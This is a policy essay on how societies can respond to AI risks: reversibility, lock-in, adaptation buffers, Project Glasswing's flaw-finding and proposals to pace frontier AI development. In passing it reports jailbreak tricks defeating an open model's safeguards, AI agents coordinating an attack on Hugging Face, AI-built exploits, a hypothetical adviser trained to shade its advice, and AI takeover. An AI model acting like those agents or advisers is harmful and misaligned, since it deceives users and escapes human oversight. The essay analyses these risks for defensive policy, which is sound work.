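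MacAskill expects that people will be able to design new beings and modify their own minds, and that some will use these abilities to make their values permanent. A commenter on his summary of the argument, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, thinks these abilities would make society less stable. Both effects seem possible, because a regime that controls how people use these abilities could become very stable, while a world in which everyone experiments with them would probably change faster than ever.

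These are good reasons to doubt predictions about millions of years, but humanity could lose its chance to respond in much less time. The regime with a 0.1% annual risk has a 74% chance of lasting 300 years, and if it ruled the world badly for that long, that would be a catastrophe.

### What is the ability to undo a decision worth?

Suppose a country is deciding whether to adopt an AI technology that yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 100 in the second period unless people reverse its adoption first. For simplicity, the example has no discounting.

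If adoption is irreversible, the country gains 20 and has an expected loss of 20, so adoption is worth 0. If the country can undo its decision, it adopts the technology, learns in the first period whether the technology is harmful, and withdraws it if so. The country gains 10 in the first period and has an 80% chance of gaining another 10 in the second, so adoption is worth 18.

The country could also wait for one period. If evidence arrives even without adoption, for example from laboratory tests, the country has an 80% chance of learning that the technology is safe and gaining 10 in the second period, so waiting is worth 8. But if evidence comes only from use, the country learns nothing by waiting. Adopting in the second period would then bring a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 20, so the country is better off never adopting, and waiting is worth 0.

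| Can people undo it? | Where evidence comes from | Adopt now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Arrives anyway | 18 | 8 |
| Yes | Only from use | 18 | 0 |
| No | Arrives anyway | 0 | 8 |
| No | Only from use | 0 | 0 |

People usually don't know for certain whether they can reverse a decision. If the probability that they can undo adoption when they need to is *p*, adopting now is worth 18*p*. When evidence will arrive even without adoption, adopting now beats waiting only if *p* is above 44%. A country that overestimates its ability to go back will therefore adopt too early, even if it is right about both the benefits and the danger.

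### Should a country wait or experiment?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. People learn about the risk as time passes, whether or not anyone is using the technology, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

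In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. It would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the new technology, and half of those sectors couldn't switch back to the old one. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%. Under these assumptions, the economy should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as people gain confidence, starting with the least dangerous sectors. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

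If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. When the potential damage is larger than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison. When the potential damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt more of the technology.

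Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because other people would suffer part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. The ideal remedy is a different tax for each sector. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until there is more evidence that it is safe.

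The model's figures of 40 and 60 years can't be applied to an AI takeoff, even a "slow" one by Christiano's measure. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the illustration, while a slow takeoff includes growth of about 19% a year. The argument for caution may still hold at that speed. The model also concerns how widely companies use a technology, so it doesn't cover harms during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

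Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people learn. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so people learn nothing by waiting. He compares this with "lab learning", in which people find harms without using the technology widely. The table shows how each kind of learning affects early adoption, compared with having no chance to learn. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

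| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; some pessimists adopt faster |
| In the lab | No effect | Optimists slow down; no effect on pessimists |

Even pessimists can have reason to adopt a reversible technology, because using it shows whether it is safe. Suppose a technology yields 10 per period, but there is a 30% chance that it also does 40 of damage per period. The expected result in the first period is −2. People then know whether the technology is safe and can stop using it if it isn't. This gives them a 70% chance of gaining 10 in the second period, which is worth 7, so adopting has an expected value of 5 over the two periods.

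Laboratory tests and real use are both realistic ways to learn about AI's harms, but they suit different harms. A laboratory can test whether a model can hack a power company. The effects of misinformation, disruption to education or job losses are much harder to measure without real use, as Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains. Testing before release therefore makes most sense for dangers that show up in the laboratory and can't be undone. People may need to see gradual social harms to understand them, and by then may be unable to reverse them.

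*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. In the two-period example, the value of such an experiment depends on how likely it is to reveal harm. Suppose adoption is irreversible, evidence comes only from use, and a tenth of the economy tries the technology first. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm, it is worth 7.2, whereas waiting and full adoption are each worth 0. But under Gans's assumption about learning, a trial this small would usually reveal nothing. The best policy would then be for 78% of the economy to adopt immediately, and even that would be worth only 0.9.

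Experiments are therefore most useful for harms that appear on a small scale. Researchers could test in a few schools whether AI tutors make children worse at mathematics, but they couldn't learn from a trial in a few towns how a national government would treat its citizens after it stopped needing their taxes.

In a later paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. This is plausible when a court can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. It is much less plausible for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for that much damage and courts may no longer exist to order payment.

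### Signs that reversal is getting harder

Regulators rarely ask how hard it would be to stop using a technology that seems to be working. They could watch for signs of lock-in, which differ depending on how it happens.

| Route | Sign that reversal is getting harder |
|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Switching to another system takes longer each year, or no alternative is in regular use |
| Lost skills | There are fewer trainees for each expert, and staff fail tests of working without AI |
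| Vested interests | More jobs, pensions and political donations depend on the AI industry |
| Governments that don't need citizens | A growing share of tax revenue comes from AI companies rather than from people's work and spending |
| Fixed goals | No group of people can change or switch off the AI that enforces the rules |

The first two signs are the easiest to check, because an organisation can try working without AI. A hospital could run one ward without it for a day, and a power company could restart part of its network by hand. Repeated tests would also give a regulator a rough estimate of *p*, the chance of being able to undo adoption, which Acemoglu and Lensman had to assume. But short tests can make going back look easier than it is. Staff might manage for a day with methods that would exhaust them in a month, and they might do well only because older colleagues remember how to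 work without AI.

Good early signs that people are losing political leverage are harder to find. Wages could mislead, since they rise before they collapse in Kulveit and colleagues' model. Tax revenue may be a better sign, but a rising share from AI companies could also mean that a government is taxing them to support everyone else. A more direct sign would be whether citizens still win when they oppose the AI industry on something that matters to it. If several years pass without voters or courts forcing a change to a major AI system, either nobody has had a good reason to try or people are losing the ability to do so.

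Signs are useful only if somebody has to respond to them. A government could require a power company to start training engineers immediately if it fails its test. In the example above, that rule would still work after 20 years without hiring, because the company would still have 50 people who can teach.

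## Can society be made better at withstanding AI harms?

Making engineers practise without AI reduces the damage from an AI failure, though it doesn't make the AI any safer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper compares this with climate policy, where governments try to cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. It cites an OECD estimate that about 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

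Bernardi and colleagues would keep restrictions on AI models, but expect them to work less well as AI gets cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can deal with each company if only three can build a dangerous model, but if 300 can, just one of them could undermine the restrictions by publishing its model without safeguards. Restrictions also get in the way of good uses, since a model that is blocked from discussing viruses is less helpful to people trying to cure diseases.

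### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid:

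- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt or less attractive. Governments can agree to help each other track and prosecute the attackers, and can get better at spotting intruders in a grid's computers before they do anything. Spotting them probably matters more here, because terrorists may have little fear of punishment.
- **Defence** makes an attempted attack less likely to cut off the power. Grid operators can use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and can warn each other about attacks under way.
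- **Remedy** limits the damage after the power goes off. Hospitals can keep backup generators, crews can practise restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

None of these has to work very well by itself. Suppose a country would otherwise suffer 80 days of blackouts from such attacks over some period. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the damage, it suffers 10. But this holds only if they fail independently. An attack that also took down the phone network could block the operators' warnings and stop the repair crews from coordinating.

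Cars are an encouraging precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, as Jamie Bernardi recounts in AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving made cars less deadly, even though the cars themselves weren't getting slower. However, this progress began more than half a century after cars went into mass production, and we may not have that long to adapt to AI.

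In this framework, resilience is a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. This is much like the response chain, except that a resilient society can start before anyone gets hurt. For example, two US government research agencies funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

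### How long is the buffer?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders against deliberate misuse know what criminals will soon be able to do and have a rough deadline to prepare for it.

The buffer ends because any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. The best model may cost more to build every year, so a government can hope to keep track of the few companies that build such models. But a terrorist who wants help with a virus needs only a model good enough to provide it. Toner thought that something that needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group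 Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that this takes a year or less.

The deadline can come even sooner, because a criminal can rent computing power to run a larger open-weight model (one that anyone can download). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on general tests. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out in November, the gap was 64 days.

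The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, based its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. So the buffer is now roughly three to seven months, depending on the capability and the test.

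Defenders could have more time to prepare than this if a company develops a capability in private and warns them early. They could have none if an attacker manages to misuse a closed model, as Chinese state-sponsored hackers did with Claude in 2025.

Some buffers have probably run out already. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had begun for AI that helps novices make known germs, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was on the cusp of giving such help. By mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, and it refused none of the risky biology tasks that a safety group gave it. Toner had suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many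 germs, but governments' preparations for the next pandemic are still patchy.

She proposes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while, which delays the buffer's end, and forecasters can identify a dangerous capability before anyone builds it, which makes the buffer start earlier. If forecasters see a capability coming a year ahead and somebody acts on the forecast, a five-month buffer becomes 17 months.

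### What can defenders fix in a few months?

Project Glasswing is the best test of this so far. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build sophisticated attacks on its own. Anthropic didn't release it to the public. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company first gave access to about 50 partners, which scanned their own code. Within two months they had found more than 10,000 flaws. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* suggests is adding to the surge in reported flaws.

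The head start lasted four or five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too could build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre also examined GLM-5.3 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

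Defenders used the head start to find far more flaws than they fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software. By November 2 the record listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 had been fixed. In the previous eight weeks Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the record. The software's maintainers also have to work out which reports are worth their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanner and judged six more to be minor.

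These figures make Glasswing look worse than it is. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of the criticism but points out that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Anthropic also updates the record only occasionally. Newer figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) show confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about one in eight.

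The number in that headline may be the most informative. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 problems in its own systems, where it has the money, staff and authority to change things. Many may have been minor, but the contrast suggests that the main obstacle is often organisational.

A fix also does nothing until people install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Mythos is faster. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, Mythos took at most 5.7 hours to build each of its successful attacks on Windows.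 A hospital may need weeks to test an update and find a safe time to switch its machines off.

Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), software makers will normally have 30 days to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it, down from 90, starting in January 2027. Anthropic argues that other people's AI is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for three months no longer protects anyone. But it accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure can take longer to fix, and it will agree a timetable for those with the maker. These systems are among the slowest to repair, and an attack on them could do the most harm.

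The table gives rough judgements of what people could finish within a buffer of three to seven months.

| Measure | Likely time | Within the buffer? |
|---|---|---|
| A large company fixes its own software | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Volunteers fix a shared open-source program | Weeks to months | Sometimes |
| A hospital or power company installs the fix everywhere | Months to years | Often not |
| A government stockpiles masks | Months, if factories have spare capacity | Perhaps |
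| Scientists develop a vaccine for a new germ | About a year in an emergency | No |
| A power company trains engineers to work without AI | Years | No |

The slower measures have to begin before anyone demonstrates the danger. Most of them are useful even if AI never causes a catastrophe, since backup generators also help in storms and masks also help in natural pandemics.

### Resilience or restriction?

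A buffer this short can be an argument for resilience, because restrictions buy so little time, or for much tougher restrictions. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) leans towards tougher restrictions. He praises Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay as among the best writing on AI, but asks what happens if they are wrong and AI starts to improve itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that this will happen by 2028. Thompson also argues that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can pose new dangers that even its developers didn't expect. In his view, this justifies extraordinary rules that "prevent private companies from selling their products and services" when those are too dangerous.

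Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The US government seems to have done all three when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience over nonproliferation, the strategy of preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and it was feasible partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants and end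 up watching anyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a government that wanted to keep a fixed AI capability out of criminals' hands would have to control more people every year. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that one technical breakthrough could suddenly defeat these controls in a society that had prepared no other defences.

They cite the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good warning against excessive caution, but it's weak evidence about catastrophes, because encryption could hide criminals' messages but couldn't help them start a pandemic.

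Kapoor and Narayanan openly acknowledge a weakness in their proposal, which is that resilience needs many bodies to act. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to get warnings and help to thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities. They accept that the US government is bad at this after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions, and they call its record on resilience underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies is tempting because the president can do it alone. They predict that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

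This admission supports Thompson's case more than they seem to acknowledge. If hospitals won't be ready within five months, the government needs an answer other than "invest in resilience" for that period. But restrictions need a competent government too. Officials who can't judge whether a model is safe could deny licenses to safe models and grant them to dangerous ones.

In practice the two approaches depend on each other, because a delay helps only as far as defenders use it, and fast repairs help little if attackers already have the capability. Suppose defenders repair 5% of the remaining weaknesses each month. In a four-month buffer they repair about 19% of the total. Doubling the buffer to eight months raises this to about 34%, and so does doubling the pace of repair. Toner, despite the title of her piece, supports delays of months or a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that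 testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard the US controls on chip exports as modest. The main disagreement is about permanent restrictions and bans on open-weight models.

Events have mostly supported Kapoor and Narayanan's view of such restrictions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is already too late to keep advanced hacking abilities from criminals. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla supports open models, and Kapoor is a fellow there. But the failure of restrictions on hacking doesn't show that resilience will succeed, and Glasswing suggests that resilience will need many more people to make repairs.

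### Could AI speed up the response?

AI might supply some of the missing labour by helping with forecasting, monitoring, safety research and policy drafting. Doing this work faster would speed up a response only if the work was causing the delay.

Forecasting and monitoring look most promising. By some measures, AI systems already forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, and they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. A government could ask them every month which dangerous capabilities are likely to be available in downloadable models within a year. Monitoring software can read far more records than people can, and it could have given OpenAI early warning of the attack on Hugging Face if anyone had been running it on the agents involved.

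Using AI to draft policy would help less than using it to notice harms and find their causes. Suppose a country's response takes seven years: three to notice the harm and find its cause, two to reach agreement, six months to draft a law and 18 months for the law to take effect. If AI drafts the law ten times as fast, the country saves about five months. If AI halves the time needed to notice the harm and find its cause, the country saves 18 months. AI might also help rivals agree by suggesting deals that each could accept, but only if they want a deal.

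AI should help safety research most on problems that have a clear test of success. Without one, AI can produce findings much faster than people can check them, as happened in Glasswing. The same models also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If takeoff would take 10 years and the necessary safety research 11, and AI makes both ten times as fast, the safety research still finishes late. AI closes the gap only if companies deliberately direct more of its help to safety research.

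Even with excellent AI tools, the speed of human decision-making would limit how quickly society could respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. An AI adviser could have summarised the options in seconds, but the president's advisers would still have needed days to argue and change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for decision-making now and removing rules that needlessly stop officials from using them.

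### Would a trustworthy adviser warn people in time?

Some people think slow harms will be manageable if AI is trustworthy, because people can ask it what is going wrong. A good AI adviser wouldn't get used to worsening conditions as people do. It could compare this year's power cuts with those of 30 years ago, notice that the longest ones happened where engineers had retired, and tell the minister. It could warn voters that they were losing influence while they still had enough influence to act. Carl Shulman's reply to Christiano relied on a similar idea. If this is right, a slow catastrophe would happen only if people were warned and carried on anyway.

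But people sometimes carry on despite a warning, as Britain did for a century after the factory inspector warned about asbestos. Even a good AI adviser would raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 worrying trends are truly dangerous, and the adviser flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It would raise 116 alarms, only 18 of them real, and a busy minister might reasonably learn to ignore it. However, AI has proved more persuasive than expert human debaters, so people might take its warnings more seriously than they took the inspector's.

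Persuasiveness is much less reassuring if the adviser is designed to favour its owner's interests. The makers of leaded petrol influenced the research on its safety, and an AI company could similarly train its adviser to be honest about medicine but slightly understate the need for AI regulation. The adviser could mislead people without saying anything false, since leaving out an inconvenient study might be enough. Governments could compare answers from several companies' models, but the companies may all want the same thing on regulation. A publicly funded adviser would avoid this problem, but the government might use it to reassure voters.

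Relying on AI advisers also makes them harder to check. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI's work to become so hard to supervise that people turn to AI auditors. People who stop doing the work may also lose the skill to judge it. A statistics office could guard against this by having its staff analyse a random sample of questions without AI and compare their answers with the AI's. These checks would cost money every year and seem pointless as long as the answers agreed, so an office under pressure would be likely to cut them.

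Even given these replies, an honest adviser would remove much of the delay in noticing a harm and finding its cause, the steps that held up some of the slowest responses. It would help much less when rivals already understand the danger and each is afraid to stop first.

### Harms that adaptation can't reach

Adaptation works best when the harm comes from outside the institutions that have to respond. If a gang hacks a hospital, the hospital, the police and the software company all want to stop it. In gradual disempowerment, the institutions that would have to respond are changing too. When a company replaces its managers with AI, neither the company nor its shareholders see this as an attack.

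Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a loss of control to AI decision-makers. For avoidance, they suggest limits on automating important decisions until AI has proved trustworthy. For defence, they suggest human oversight, rigorous audits and whistleblower protection. For remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from powerful positions, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

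These are good ideas, but they depend on people keeping the power that the harm takes away. An agency can remove an AI executive only if its officials understand the company well enough to run it without one and the government doesn't need the company's goodwill. There is also no clear buffer, because no demonstration marks the start of the danger. Bernardi and colleagues also recognise that some harms are much easier to deal with early. Their example is automation that causes enough unemployment to destabilise society, which would be harder to repair than the first job losses.

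Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument for buffers because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. If a hostile AI had taken control, nobody would be able to carry out a remedy. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats, economic disruption and international conflict all arrived within a few years.

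Limiting the automation of important decisions is the measure that acts most directly on the cause of a gradual loss of human influence. But it is hardly adaptation in the original sense, which takes the spread of AI as given. A country that bars AI from running companies, ministries and armies is deciding how far AI will spread.

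## Would slowing AI produce a better response?

A country that can limit how widely companies use AI could also try pacing, which means limiting how fast AI improves so that safety work and government can keep up. Pacing would give people more time for every step of the response chain, but governments have often wasted the time they had and might waste this time too.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country is under intense pressure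 not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The request is modest but useful, because the tools need to be built before an emergency.

### What is the extra time for?

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

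When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in much more informative ways, so researchers can investigate why and test remedies. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers use the time to make AI do what people intend. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how society should use AI.

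This is a good argument about laboratory research, but a weaker one about institutions. Governments can draft laws and train inspectors without having a dangerous model to study, and both take years. A government that had started in 2023 would be much further along. The argument could also justify waiting too long, because next year's models will probably be both more informative and more dangerous than this year's.

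Extra safety research may matter more than extra time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51% in the model. A 25% chance falls to 14%. This shift doesn't delay any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point.

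But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a slowdown of many years would achieve. It also assumes that more computing power reliably produces more knowledge about safety. And a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be a terrible result.

### How would pacing work?

Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

The first is to put independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators don't slow AI development themselves, but they make it possible to believe a company that says it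 is slowing down. Evaluators inside OpenAI might also have warned its security managers about the agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

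*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible US law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block a dangerous model, even one that a company uses only internally.

The most concrete new idea is to require companies that train a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to keep humans involved in a process that might otherwise run from one model to the next without anyone understanding it.

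A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up. The company would also send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model when the wait began, so it couldn't test one version and use another.

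The same post warns that some problems in more capable models are hard to find in a short test, including those that involve large groups of agents or very long tasks. The Hugging Face incident took about two months to go from the first note between agents to the attack. A two-week test might have revealed only an odd message or two.

Anthropic's own first steps fall far short of the proposed law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and that it is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading after the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors apparently didn't think a 14-day wait would ruin the company.

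### How much time would it buy?

The best estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants stronger limits than Amodei does. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for two milestones: AI that can do all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
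|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying one model's initial training by six weeks gains even less time. The group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The gain is small because the company's researchers keep working during those six weeks, so they can start the training with better methods.

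These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. This is generous, because Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. The 14-day estimate assumes the wait continues throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Any mistake in that model would affect both sets of estimates, so this isn't independent confirmation. But the paper helps explain why the delays are small. During the wait, researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The total delay can be longer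 than the wait, presumably because each late AI model also delays the next.

Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide Amodei's extra year or two. If the delay were proportional to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and a two-year delay would require nearly a year. But in their two estimates, the longer wait produces slightly less delay per day than the shorter one, so the waits needed might be longer.

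Limiting computing power might gain more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of its computing power that a company can use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% for this, 19% to serve customers and only 4% for other research, including safety. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Companies could use the spare computing power to serve customers or research safety instead of leaving expensive chips idle.

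Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any detail of their plan. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use that year to set up something more lasting. Setting politics aside, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours combining a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows progress immediately and the wait has more lasting benefits.

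### Would that be long enough?

The table compares three possible delays with how long some responses took. Each percentage is the delay as a share of the time the response took.

| Response | Time taken | 5-month delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia accepts a review's recommendations after the Medicare breach | 5 months | 100% | More than 100% | More than 100% |
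| First binding US rules on companion chatbots | 2 years | 21% | 50% | 100% |
| Most of the EU's high-risk AI rules | 6 years 8 months | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Treaty to protect the ozone layer | 13 years | 3% | 8% | 15% |

A delay only has to cover the time by which a response would otherwise be late. If a country needs 24 months to act and has 20, a five-month delay gives it enough time. But nobody knows in advance how late a response will be. Suppose a response is equally likely to take any time up to ten years, and the harm becomes irreversible after five. A delay of four months raises the chance of responding in time from 50% to about 53%, and a delay of two years raises it to 70%.

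So a few months would mostly help people finish work they have already started, such as repairing software flaws that AI has found. That wouldn't be enough time for a legislature to draft and pass a new law. Amodei seems to understand this. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a walking, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

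The best argument for a short waiting period is that people could lengthen it later. Setting up the agency, the auditors and the tests would take a long time, but once they exist, extending the wait from 60 days to 300 takes only a decision. Lifland also values Anthropic's 14 days partly as practice. Being able to extend the wait matters more than the two to four weeks the wait itself might gain, so long as somebody is willing to extend it when the evidence gets worse.

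### Why not just stop?

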